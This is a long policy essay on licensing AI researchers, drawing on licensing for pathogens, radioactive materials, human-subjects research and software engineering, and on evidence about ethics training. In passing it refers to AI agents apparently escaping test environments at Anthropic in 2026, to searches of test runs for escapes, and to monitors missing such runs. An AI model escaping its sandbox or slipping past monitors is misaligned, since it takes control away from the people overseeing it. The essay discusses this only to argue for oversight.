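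This check covers a person's background rather than her skill. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* excludes people on grounds including a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, granted 4,210 approvals in 2024 and barred 18 people. Seven of them were barred for being in the country unlawfully, the most common reason.

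The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training* requires the laboratory to train approved people before they enter the area, or within a year of their approval if that comes sooner. The laboratory must repeat the training every year and record how it verified that each person understood it.

The 230 registered organizations had 196 inspections in 2024. A researcher can lose her access, and the CDC's *Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance* lists fines of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organization. Someone who knowingly holds a select agent without registration faces up to five years in prison, and a person on the barred list who holds one faces up to ten.

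Laboratories sometimes pay settlements for allegedly giving people access without approval. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) reports that a laboratory paid $250,000 over allegations that it had given access to an unapproved person, who later proved to be on the barred list. The office's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022) describes a settlement over two people who lacked current approval.

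The program reports that since 2003, work with select agents in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no known illness among the public. That is a good record, but nobody knows what would have happened without personal clearance, and these laboratories take many other precautions.

The restrictions also cover only part of biology. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* says that no overarching federal law provides enforceable penalties for unsafe laboratory work outside this program, and that federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research. That second gap would be serious in AI, where companies do much of the most advanced work.

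### Radioactive materials

American universities usually hold one license for radioactive materials and decide for themselves which of their scientists may work under it. At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the university and delegates some oversight to an internal radiation safety committee, which approves particular faculty members as "authorized users". In some states, a state regulator takes the federal agency's place.

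The University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Radioactive Materials Authorization* requires specific authorization from the committee and the safety office before anyone uses radioactive material. Users must apply again to change their work or renew their authorization. Abilene Christian University's *Radiation Safety Manual* (2026) assigns the daily work to a radiation safety officer, who approves users, reviews their procedures, trains everyone at the start and then once a year, and hands out the badges that measure exposure.

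The regulator inspects the university, and the university's officer monitors the scientists. A careless scientist can lose her authorization. Landauer, a radiation-monitoring company, notes that license holders can be fined or lose their licenses for violating the conditions. Because a university's scientists share one license, one laboratory's carelessness can endanger the others' research. That gives colleagues a selfish reason to object, which they would not have if each scientist held a separate license.

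### Research on people

In the United States, a review board must approve most federally funded studies of people before they begin. Since 2000 the National Institutes of Health has also required the key people on its grants to have training in protecting participants, which universities typically provide as an online course. The board can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions, and the Food and Drug Administration can disqualify a researcher from testing new drugs. Federal investigators mostly respond to complaints and reports rather than making routine visits.

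This system involves no dangerous substance that could be locked away, and a study can be as simple as an online questionnaire. Researchers comply largely because the funders, employers and journals they depend on ask whether a board approved the work.

The system is weakest where researchers need none of these. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to study how emotions spread. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the results in 2014, and its editor noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules. A similar exemption for private AI companies would leave out many of the researchers it is most important to license.

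### Testing AI research against the same conditions

The rules for work with animals, pathogens and radiation depend on several shared conditions. The work involves a scarce material or a fixed site, so inspectors know where to look. The rules specify which acts need permission, and there is a settled standard for doing them safely. Inspectors can check the work, and an employer or funder can shut it down. Research on people involves no scarce material and often no fixed site, so its rules depend more on employers and funders.

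AI research meets some of these conditions, depending on who does it. A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable models on large computing clusters. An open model is one whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, so anyone can download and change it.

| Condition | Frontier laboratory | Researcher with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material or fixed site | Large clusters for training, though many tests need far less | Almost none, since anyone can copy the model and run it on an ordinary or rented machine |
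| Defined act | Possible for large training runs and tests of hacking agents | Possible to define, but hard to observe |
| Settled standard | Partial, and it changes within months | Even less settled, with little guidance for small groups |
| Inspector | Outside evaluators, who mostly depend on the company's cooperation | Usually nobody |
| Someone who can stop the work | The company, or a government with legal power over it | A university or funder, if there is one |

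Computing clusters are a poor guide to where the danger is, although a government could find them fairly easily because they are expensive and use a great deal of electricity. The 2026 incidents at Anthropic happened during tests in an environment that an outside firm ran, so a license limited to the company's own buildings and training runs would not have covered them. A license would have to include contractors and apply wherever someone runs a hazardous experiment.

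Copying is a larger problem. Inspectors can remove the anthrax from a laboratory that loses its registration, but no regulator can collect every copy of a model once its developer has published it. Licensing the people who train frontier models could influence which models developers publish in future, though it would do little about models people have already downloaded.

Defining which acts need a license is also hard. British law can list procedures on animals, and American law can list microbes. A comparable AI rule could name training runs above a certain amount of computing, or experiments that give an agent tools for breaking into other systems. Neither rule would have covered the 2022 drug-discovery experiment. To cover it, a government would have had to license either much harmless chemistry or an act that the scientists had not recognized as dangerous, so training suits their case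 better than a license does.

Safe practice in AI also changes too fast for existing licensing regimes to keep up. British accreditation bodies approve a training course in animal research for up to five years, with a formal review after two or three. Within one summer, Anthropic reversed part of its advice on how to instruct models in tests. The law could set a few lasting duties for licensed AI researchers, such as testing whether an environment is sealed, and leave the methods to guidance that a regulator can change quickly.

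A frontier laboratory can cut off a researcher's access to its models within minutes, so it could enforce a license more easily than most employers. It may not want to, because stopping an experiment could delay a product. An outside inspector therefore needs the power to examine records and stop work even if the laboratory objects. Independent researchers who use open models may have no employer to stop them, and a regulator may not know they exist.

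### Kahn's proposal to license life scientists

In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the physician Laura Kahn (2009) argued that the United States should consider licensing researchers who handle dangerous pathogens. The country had recently built more high-containment laboratories, which increased the number of people with the skills and access to cause harm. She wrote that the public depends on these researchers' competence and good intentions as much as it does on those of pilots and physicians, who need licenses.

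A rule from 2005 already required individual clearance, so Kahn exaggerated when she said that federal oversight had focused on pathogens rather than on the people who handle them. But clearance is mainly a background check, and she wanted researchers to show that they could do the work safely.

She described two possible versions. The first is based on pilot licenses, which are student, recreational, private or commercial depending on the pilot's skill and training. A young scientist would get a student license, and would need more training and a higher license to work in a laboratory with stricter containment. The second is based on the licensing of physicians, who take exams at several points in their training. Scientists who wanted to use select agents would then apply for a separate number, much as doctors register with the Drug Enforcement Administration to prescribe narcotics. In either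 version, students would learn about laboratory safety and dual-use research.

For AI researchers, a license modeled on the pilot's looks more practical than one modeled on the physician's. A government could require a license only for experiments that need strict isolation, and a higher grade of license for the most hazardous ones. Physician licensing assumes a common route into the profession, but AI researchers come from computing, physics, linguistics and other fields, sometimes without a degree.

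AI research could also borrow medicine's separation of minimum competence from expertise. As Kahn explains, American states license physicians to practice, while professional boards certify specialists after further training and exams. AI could have a short compulsory license for a few hazardous experiments and a more demanding voluntary certificate for specialists.

Arturo Casadevall, then at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, objected that it was already hard to attract good people to work with select agents. A license would add paperwork to a system he thought was "sinking under current regulations". In AI, the paperwork would burden a three-person university group far more than a large company that can hire staff to handle it. That could drive independent researchers out of safety testing and leave companies with fewer outside critics.

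Casadevall also saw no evidence that licenses would prevent deliberate misuse. Kahn largely agrees, noting that licensing pilots did not prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001, although she adds that the government had information about the attackers and failed to act on it. She concludes that licenses could make laboratories safer but may not stop people who intend harm. The objection is stronger for AI, because a malicious person can download an open model without working in a licensed laboratory. An AI license should therefore aim to prevent accidents and carelessness, and its supporters shouldn't promise protection against terrorists.

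Licensing only hazardous work also requires a list of what is hazardous, and Kahn shows how badly people can disagree about one. Scientists asked why the select agent list included a fungus that anyone can find in the environment and that usually causes mild illness. Others questioned how the government had chosen the entries, since HIV was missing. When SARS appeared in 2003, 13 researchers urged the government not to list the virus, because security rules would slow work on treatments. The government left it off, and scientists could share samples across borders without those restrictions. People would have the same dispute over a list of hazardous AI models whenever defenders needed to study a new model quickly, which would happen much more often than new epidemics do.

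### A seal of approval

NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a voluntary seal of approval for researchers who follow agreed practices. Organizations that control something researchers need would ask to see the seal. These could include DNA suppliers, collections of pathogen samples, journals and funders. The practices would include assessing risk before a dangerous experiment and considering before publication whether the results are hazardous. NTI planned to begin with one or two organizations, in synthetic biology and virology.

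The seal would legally be only a certificate, but if every funder and journal in a field required it, few researchers could realistically refuse. Funders and journals can therefore get much of the effect of a license without a new law.

NTI describes a seal for researchers, but gatekeepers could award one to institutions instead. That would probably work better in AI, because an institution owns the machines, keeps the logs and can pay someone to monitor experiments at night. Its precautions can also stay in place after the one researcher who understood them leaves. Companies that rent out computing power could ask for the seal, as could conferences, funders and developers that restrict access to their most capable models.

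An institutional seal would shut out independent researchers unless a university or nonprofit agreed to sponsor them. It could also hide one careless team inside a generally careful organization. Gatekeepers compete with each other, so a computing company that required the seal might lose customers to one that didn't. Scientific conferences have more leverage, because researchers want to publish at the prestigious ones and can't easily replace them. But gatekeepers have no leverage over someone who has already downloaded a model and doesn't want to publish.

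### When AI systems do much of the research

All of these schemes assume that the person with the credential does the work, or at least most of the thinking behind it. At some companies this is becoming less true. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work.

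Anthropic reported both figures about itself and used its own models to produce the ratings behind the second. The share of code also doesn't measure the share of decisions, since a person can write very little and still decide what to build. Neither figure covers other companies or universities. If the figures are roughly right, though, a researcher at Anthropic may now be responsible for experiments in which she wrote hardly any of the code and made only some of the choices.

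When an AI agent does a licensed researcher's work, it is unclear what her license shows. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, observes that licensing bodies have no vocabulary for this situation. People used to take competent-looking work as a sign of a competent person, but AI systems can now produce such work cheaply. The paper is an opinion piece and has no data on licensed professionals, but the problem is easy to see in an AI laboratory. Suppose a researcher earned her license by showing that she could configure a sealed environment. If an agent now writes the configuration and she approves it without looking, her license is no evidence that the environment is sealed.

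Lovén suggests narrower credentials that cover a particular way of working with AI, and compares them to the ratings that allow a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft. Another suggestion is to certify the workflow itself, including the software and the checks around it. An employer would learn more from either than from a general license. But both would go out of date whenever a company changed its model or tools, and a rating for one company's system might mean little at another.

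### Licensing the person who answers for the work

A license could instead go to whoever is accountable for an experiment, whether a person or an AI carries it out. One of Lovén's proposals is a credential that makes its holders strictly liable, or responsible even when not at fault, for any AI-produced work they sign.

In Britain, the holder of a project license for animal research is responsible for all the procedures that other people perform under it. Imperial College London's *FOI response IMPFOI 24 158, Instances of non compliance* records a 2019 case in which someone took blood from two animals after completing the training and applying for a personal license, but before receiving it. The regulator reprimanded the project license holder and required them to retrain. The college lists no penalty for the person who took the blood.

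In an AI laboratory, the agent does the work of the personal license holder, and the researcher is in the position of the project license holder. The comparison fails for punishment, because a technician who mistreats an animal can lose a license and perhaps a job, whereas an agent has neither. Any deterrent has to target the people who set the agent's limits, check its surroundings and decide whether to let it run.

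Those people may have too much to check. Anthropic had to go through 141,006 test runs when it looked for escapes. At ten minutes each (an assumed figure), one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to read them all. The person who signs therefore has to rely on samples and on monitoring software, which may itself be an AI system. A license exam for this role should test whether candidates can choose which runs to read, find out what a monitor misses and recognize when there are more runs than anyone can supervise. Regulators could also limit how many agents one person may be responsible for.

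Without such limits, a license could serve only to identify the person to blame. Strict liability makes this worse, because a researcher could follow every rule and still face ruin when an agent damages another company's systems. She would also be unable to pay for most of the damage. The British animal regulator spreads responsibility more widely. Of the 177 sanctions and pieces of advice it issued in 2024, 68 went to personal license holders, 44 to project license holders, 61 to holders of licenses for research sites, and four to people without licenses. An AI regulator could similarly hold the researcher responsible for the checks she promised to make, and the company responsible for its staffing, monitoring and agreements with contractors.

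AI research could borrow the structure of the licensing system for radioactive materials. A government would license the company, and an internal committee would name the people who may run each kind of hazardous experiment. Before an agent started, one of these people would confirm that she had tested its isolation herself or seen the test results. The committee could withdraw her authorization immediately if she skipped this step. Government inspectors could read the committee's records and examine a sample of runs, including those at outside firms. The company would risk its license if the committee protected careless researchers.

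University groups working with open models could have a lighter requirement, modeled on the rules for research with human subjects. A funder would ask for a named, trained person and a short review before paying for a hazardous project, and a conference could ask for the same before publishing the results. These checks would miss someone who works alone on a private computer and doesn't plan to publish. A government could reach her only by monitoring what people run on their own machines, which would be a large intrusion on privacy for the sake of a licensing scheme.

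## Licensing software engineers and AI engineers

Software engineering is the closest precedent for a license in AI research. People in both fields write code, often without a degree in the subject, and most work for companies. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. So few people took the exam that its organizers dropped it after the 2019 sitting. Legal scholars and ethicists have since proposed licenses for AI engineers, and some of the objections to these proposals are more than 25 years old.

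### The Texas license

Since 1937, Texas has reserved the professional title "engineer" for people with a state license. By the late 1990s, the term "software engineer" was so common that this rule had become awkward to apply. In June 1998, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a specialty. Its representatives said the reason was "to assure the public safety."

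American engineers usually get a license by completing an accredited degree, passing an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, working for four years, and then passing a second exam in their specialty. There was no specialty exam in software, so the first applicants in Texas used a waiver that let people with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, skip both exams if enough licensed engineers endorsed them. Donald Bagert, who sat on the Texas licensing board's software advisory committee, reported in Communications of the ACM that 44 people held the license in May 2002. Their employers included IBM, Motorola, the state transportation department and the US Air Force.

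Opponents tried to stop the scheme early with a 1999 bill in the Texas Legislature, which would have suspended the license until an advisory committee had reported. The bill died in committee. Some also predicted that companies would leave the state, but Bagert knew of no evidence that any had.

Two professors at Rice University in Houston had feared a different harm. They thought universities would seek accreditation so that their students could be licensed, and that accreditors would then impose a standard curriculum. After four years they concluded, in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* in Communications of the ACM, that the license had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it. The only change they reported at Rice was renaming their software engineering course "software construction".

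Texas ended the experience-only route in 2006. For the next seven years, a software engineer who wanted a license had to pass an exam in some other branch of engineering. Supporters expected demand to grow once a software exam existed. Laplante predicted in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licenses for certain software engineers by 2013, and that all states probably would within a few years.

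The software engineering exam began in 2013. According to NCEES, the national council that runs American engineering exams, 81 candidates took it over five sittings. This total appears to leave out the last two sittings, because the exam was held once a year and NCEES gave the figure when it announced the closure in 2018. For the April 2018 sitting, 19 people registered. *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), from the National Society of Professional Engineers, compares the exam with others held once a year. In 2017, the software engineering exam had 15 first-time candidates, while agricultural and biological engineering had 37 and chemical engineering had 317.

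### Why hardly anyone took the exam

Most software engineers did not legally need the license. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts a company's full-time employees when they work only on products the company makes, and it counts software as a product. The exemption does not cover people who offer engineering services to the public, so the license mainly affected consultants. Most other states have a similar exemption for industry.

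The exemption cannot be the whole explanation, because it also covers chemical engineers in industry, and they took their exam about 20 times as often. The fundamentals exam includes chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which chemical engineers have usually studied and many programmers have not. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, names that exam as an obstacle for competent software engineers. An NCEES official gave two more reasons in NSPE's report: few people with software degrees were taking even the first exam, and state boards were not regulating the profession.

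The failure therefore shows that a credential attracts few people when most of them can work without it and half the syllabus is irrelevant to their jobs. It does not show whether a compulsory license would make software safer, because the people who write most software never had to hold one. Nobody seems to have compared the work of the 44 Texans with that of their unlicensed colleagues.

Texas could have gone further, because the same section of the law lets the board require a licensed engineer to design and seal particular products used by the public if this is necessary for public safety. To seal a design is to sign off on it and take responsibility for it. A state could use a similar power for a few hazardous AI products without licensing everyone who writes code.

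### The ACM's objections

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, opposed the Texas license almost from the start. Its council voted in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. In June 2000 the ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, another professional body, because it thought the committee had become too involved in promoting licensing. Communications of the ACM explains that the public would take a license as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable systems, and the council thought nobody knew enough to give that assurance.

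Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* reports that most of the ACM's advisers worried that its involvement in the Texas exam would give people a false sense of security. A member of the public might still reasonably think that some test is better than none, and a minority of the advisers wanted to help with the exam. Some hoped that licensing would make the field mature.

The ACM then asked a task force to study software that can injure or kill people, such as programs in aircraft and medical devices. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired it, give its reasons for rejecting a license in Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* Several apply to AI with little change:

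- The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, so its content would usually be out of date.
- Licenses in most states lasted for life, and most states did not require further education.
- Candidates had challenged subjectively marked questions in court, so NCEES had switched entirely to multiple choice.
- Someone would have to decide whether testers, project managers and people who configure bought software also needed a license.

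The third point is a serious problem for a compulsory AI exam, because a candidate who loses her livelihood over an examiner's judgment has a strong reason to sue. A short practical test with an objective result, such as whether the candidate finds an open internet connection, would be easier to defend than an essay on whether to publish.

Knight and Leveson also expected licensing to expose engineers to malpractice suits. American courts had refused to hear such claims against programmers, partly because programming was not a licensed profession. If licensing changed that, insurers and juries might decide what counts as good practice, and an engineer might have to choose between the method that protects her in court and the one she thinks is safest.

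### Three proposals for AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants AI engineers to be subject to malpractice suits. Her article in the *Washington University Law Review* (Sharma, 2025) proposes that only licensed engineers be allowed to build commercial AI products. She cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks, as an example of what goes wrong without licensing. Reviewers later found basic errors in how developers had trained and tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some.

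In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) describes how licensing AI engineers would work. Congress or the states would first pass a law requiring a license. A body of AI engineers would then decide who needs one, what degrees, exams or experience it requires, and how engineers must do their work. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a tribunal, which could fine her or take away her license. People harmed by her work could also sue. A court would judge her by the customs of her profession, so she would not be liable merely because a system had failed. Sharma expects employers to pay for her insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

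This would bind company employees, which is its most important difference from the Texas license. It would still leave out many AI researchers because it concerns commercial products. A student who releases a hacking tool for free might never need a license. The scientists in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment might not have needed one either, unless the licensing body counted their company's internal software as a commercial product.

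In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt suggests a narrower start, first licensing developers of systems that carry elevated risk or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that a doctor or lawyer needs a license, while someone who builds a system to replace part of their judgment does not. Starting with a few uses would leave fewer people to examine and make it easier to agree on what they should know. But it assumes that developers know in advance how their systems will be used, and someone who trains a general-purpose model may not know that a police force will adopt it.

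Mittelstadt also doubts that a professional code can do much. He argues that AI development, unlike medicine, lacks a shared aim, centuries of accumulated norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and penalties that can end a career. He cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior. Codes made a difference only where organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

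The third proposal is also modeled on medicine. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) propose requiring a license for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI systems. National associations would keep registers of working developers and write a professional code. Developers who broke the code could lose their licenses, even if their employers had told them to do so.

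People sometimes suggest an "AI driver's license" instead. One reader commenting on *Licensing AI Engineers*, a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), argued that a driver's test sets a minimum standard and excludes only people who cannot meet it. A comparable test could cover a few basic precautions for using powerful models and take an afternoon. Training companies in Germany already sell short courses called *KI-Führerschein* ("AI driver's license"), but people can lawfully use AI without one, so it is a certificate rather than a license. A driver's license is also easier to enforce than an AI license would be, because the police can stop a car.

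### The social dilemma

Strümke and colleagues begin with a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the discrimination would make the tool perform worse. When she tells her managers, they threaten to replace her. Society would be better off if every developer refused to continue, but each one who refuses risks her job. Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma and say developers often ask them at conferences whether to take that risk.

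An example with invented numbers shows how a shared code could help. Suppose an engineer's job is worth 10 points to her, and she loses 2 if an unsafe product is released, because she has to live in a society that uses it. If she refuses to work on it, her company looks for a replacement. If it finds one, it fires her. Otherwise, it drops the product and keeps her. The table shows her result in each case.

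| | Someone else would do the work | Everyone else would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **She does the work** | 8 | 8 |
| **She refuses** | −2 | 10 |

If an engineer expects a colleague to take over when she refuses to work on a product, refusing would lose her the job and the product would come out anyway. If she expects everyone else to refuse too, refusing is her best choice. A code that everyone has to follow could give her good reason to expect that, so her behavior could change without her becoming a better person.

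If she thinks the probability that everyone else would refuse is *q*, refusing is worth 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 12*q* − 2, to her on average. Doing the work is worth 8, so refusing is the better choice only if *q* is above 10/12, or about 83%.

A penalty lowers this threshold. Suppose an engineer who does the unsafe work has a 30% chance of losing her license, and with it the job worth 10 points. Doing the work is now worth 8 − 3 = 5 on average, and she does better by refusing if *q* is above 7/12, or about 58%.

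The number of possible replacements also matters. If each would refuse with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that all refuse is 81% with two replacements, 59% with five and 53% with six. Without the penalty, she could not refuse safely even if there were only two. With the penalty, she could refuse safely if there were five, but not six. A large company can ask far more than six people, so the code works only if nearly every qualified person follows it, or if the penalty is much more certain than in this example.

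Strümke and colleagues expect a mandatory license to make replacement very unlikely, because employers would know that all developers follow the same code. That is too optimistic if a company can give the work to an unlicensed contractor, an office in another country or an AI agent. The bottom right cell also rests on the assumption that a company which cannot replace her will forgive her, but it could pass her over for promotion instead. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that professional codes may have less effect than they believe, and that nobody can test such a policy on whole societies in a controlled trial.

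### Do employers or engineers decide?

A licensed engineer still works for an employer. Mittelstadt warns that focusing on individual ethics directs attention to a few bad engineers and away from companies whose business depends on unsafe products. Large teams build AI systems, so an investigator can rarely trace a fault to one person.

Sharma replies that managers depend on what engineers tell them is feasible. She compares the company to a hospital, which may want to cut its budget but cannot if the cuts would force its doctors to commit malpractice. An engineer could similarly refuse to skip a safety check, and a company that forced engineers to break their profession's standards would risk a lawsuit.

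The hospital comparison only partly supports her. Doctors can refuse because regulators, insurers and courts also hold the hospital responsible for its patients. If the law held only the engineer responsible, a company could pay her insurance and treat the premium as a cost of doing business. A license would give the engineer a reason to refuse, but the company would be more likely to listen if it had legal duties too. Strümke and colleagues themselves say that a professional code needs to accompany regulation of companies.

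### No agreed standard

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the legal scholar Bryan Choi observes that people who think AI developers owe the public special duties disagree about what those duties are. Choi is more skeptical about a professional standard for AI engineers than about one for ordinary programmers, because AI engineering is so young.

Sharma thinks the field's youth is a reason to start licensing. She argues that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. Some engineers already build models without understanding the statistics involved. Researchers have methods for finding bias in data and for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A licensing body could require these methods now and add others as evidence accumulates.

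Her reply is convincing for gross errors, such as testing a medical tool on the data used to train it, but less so for disputes over release, where a rule adopted too early could punish the people who turn out to be right. The ACM's worry about false assurance also remains. A state could reduce it by licensing people for a specific task, such as testing hacking agents, and saying plainly that the license covers nothing else.

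### Moving the work abroad

Another reader of Schneier's blog argued that licensing in one country would achieve little against a worldwide danger because the research would move elsewhere. The reader cited human cloning and risky virus research as precedents but gave no evidence that licensing or similar rules caused them to move. Schneier sees the appeal of licensing AI engineers but doubts that it is feasible.

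The Texas experience is weak evidence against the prediction. Companies apparently stayed, but the law exempted their employees, so they had little reason to leave. A license required of every AI engineer at a large laboratory would give companies a stronger reason to leave.

Governments can make it harder for companies to avoid licensing by moving developers abroad. They can require a licensed engineer to sign off on any high-risk product before it is sold in the country, wherever it was developed. This would suit Sharma's proposal, which already concerns commercial products. The requirement would not cover research that nobody intends to sell, or a model that anyone can download from a foreign website.

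### Barriers to entry

A profession that controls who can join can keep out competitors and raise its members' pay. Sharma concedes that her proposal could create protectionist barriers and extortionate insurance costs. She argues that licensing companies or products would be worse for competition, because large companies can most easily afford to comply. An engineer who holds her own license can take it to a new company and show it to investors.

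The harm depends heavily on the entry requirements. If applicants needed an accredited degree, many competent people would have to leave the field or go back to university. Knight and Leveson pointed out that many good software engineers had no computer science degree. Texas partly avoided this with its waiver for 12 years of experience, although that is a very long time in AI. An exam open to anyone would exclude fewer people. Mittelstadt's plan to license only high-risk work would too, provided beginners could practice under a license holder's supervision.

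### Free speech and code

American law makes it difficult to require a license for writing or publishing code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Someone who needed a government permit to publish a program, or a paper about one, would have a good case against the requirement.

The protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did when run and only incidentally restricted its expressive content. Requiring a license to run a hacking agent or sell a medical model would therefore be easier to defend than requiring one to describe either in public.

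Calling the license a professional one would not remove the free-speech problem. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. A federal court also ruled in 2018 that Oregon's restriction on the title "engineer" was unconstitutional. The state's engineering board had fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticized the timing of traffic lights and described himself as an engineer. An AI license would be easier to defend in court if it covered specific hazardous acts and did not restrict job titles.

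### Duties on companies and auditors

The software license has changed little since the national exam ended. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Engineering and Land Surveying Practice Acts and Rules* (2026) still includes the exemption for company employees. According to Fordham, a witness mentioned Sharma's proposal at a hearing of a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

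Lawmakers have mostly focused on organizations rather than individual engineers. Illinois lawmakers have pursued outside audits of large AI developers, and California lawmakers have pursued a state registry of AI auditors. An audit requirement puts the duty on the company, which can decide how to train and supervise its researchers. A registry is closer to a license, but it covers auditors rather than researchers. It might still influence researchers, because they have a reason to keep a record of an isolation check if an auditor asks for it.

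The European Union has come closest to a general training requirement. Under Article 4 of its AI Act, which applied from February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They had to consider what each person already knew and how that person would use the system, so an engineer who tested hacking agents might need more than a general course. The article did not require an exam or a certificate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the obligation on companies and having governments and the Commission encourage such training instead. The proposal was part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

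Neither version gives researchers a credential they could lose. The AI Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university group could build a hazardous tool for its own experiments without having to train anyone.

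## Teaching the first cohort: what training changes in the people who take it

The "AI literacy" duty in the EU's AI Act was based on the assumption that people who take a course will work differently afterwards. Many universities require doctoral students to take a research integrity course on the same assumption. Researchers have evaluated such courses many times, but usually by asking participants what they know or think. The few who checked participants' behavior found that many courses changed it very little. The best evidence of lasting change comes from a two-year program that taught young biologists how to teach.

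### Courses in research integrity

*Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (Marusic, Wager and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 31 studies with 9,571 participants. The courses and outcomes differed so much that the reviewers did not calculate an average effect, and they rated the evidence as very low quality. Training had some effect on attitudes, but its effect on knowledge was minimal or short-lived. None of the studies tested whether a course stops people from inventing or falsifying data.

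Two-thirds of the studies were about plagiarism, and these included the most encouraging results. Students generally plagiarized less after training that had them practice paraphrasing or use software that detects copied text, although some studies found no improvement. Most participants were undergraduates, and most studies followed them for only a short time. Of the 15 randomized trials, only three involved working scientists or journal authors.

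Two of those three trials tested a form instead of a course. A medical journal published in Croatia varied the form on which authors stated what each had contributed to a paper. The form's design affected how truthful the answers were and how many of the listed people met the criteria for authorship. Members of the review team had worked on both trials. A form may change only what people report, but everyone who submits a paper has to fill it in, including those who would never attend a course.

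A 2017 meta-analysis by Logan Watts and colleagues pooled 66 studies of ethics courses for scientists and found that participants' scores improved on average. Most of those scores came from tests and written scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how people behave at work. A 2021 meta-analysis by Johannes Katsarov and colleagues compared teaching methods and found that courses worked best when learners became emotionally involved in deciding how to handle a problem. Purely intellectual discussion of ethical problems, which many teachers regard as the ideal, worked less well.

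Some training may do harm. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (Van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study in which Alison Antes and colleagues tested 173 people from 40 courses at American universities and medical schools. Participants' decisions about written ethical problems did not improve, and those about business matters such as bidding for contracts got worse. Participants also became less inclined to seek help and more willing to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding responsibility. Antes and colleagues suggested that a course may make people overconfident or teach them mainly to stay out of trouble. The decisions were hypothetical, but the result is worrying for AI safety, where a researcher who has just had a near-miss needs to ask for help and admit what happened.

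Courses are hard to compare because their teachers rarely measure the same thing. When two courses both report success, one may have taught people the rules while the other made them feel more confident. Van Loon and colleagues found 162 articles that evaluated courses in responsible research or presented a way to evaluate them. Only 46 described a measure as validated, meaning that somebody had checked whether it gives consistent results and captures what it is supposed to. After asking experts for further suggestions, the reviewers found 15 measures that they could obtain, that concerned research practice and that had published evidence behind them. They judged the evidence strong for three.

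*What Research Institutions Can Do to Foster Research Integrity* describes the evidence on improving research practice as "often of poor quality, negative or both". That description is harsh but fair. Such evidence does not show that courses are useless, however, because poor studies can miss real effects as well as report false ones.

### Good intentions after a course

A course in Brazil shows that people can intend to do much more than they actually do. *Fostering open science and responsible research practices* (Cenci, Correa and colleagues, 2025) describes an 85-hour online course of lectures, workshops and self-study, offered to all of the roughly 2,600 graduate students at a university. It taught them to register a study before running it, publish their plans and share their data. Eighty-four students finished, and 80 let the researchers use their results.

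Before the course, seven of the 80 students had an account on the Open Science Framework, a website where scientists can register studies and share protocols, analysis plans, data sets and preprints. Afterwards, 78 had one, and more students said they intended to register studies and publish protocols. But after six months, and again after twelve, the researchers found none of these in any of the accounts. The number of projects had risen from seven to ten.

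Some students may have shared work on other websites, where the researchers did not look, and others may have had nothing ready to share within a year. There was also no control group to show what the students would have done without the course. Even so, these were volunteers who had completed a long course, the people one would expect to change.

During a workshop, the teachers invited students to open an account on the site, and nearly all of them did. The teachers also demonstrated how to register a study and publish a protocol, but no student went on to do either there. Students may have done only what they had practiced. A certifier who counted accounts would have overestimated how much the course changed what students did.

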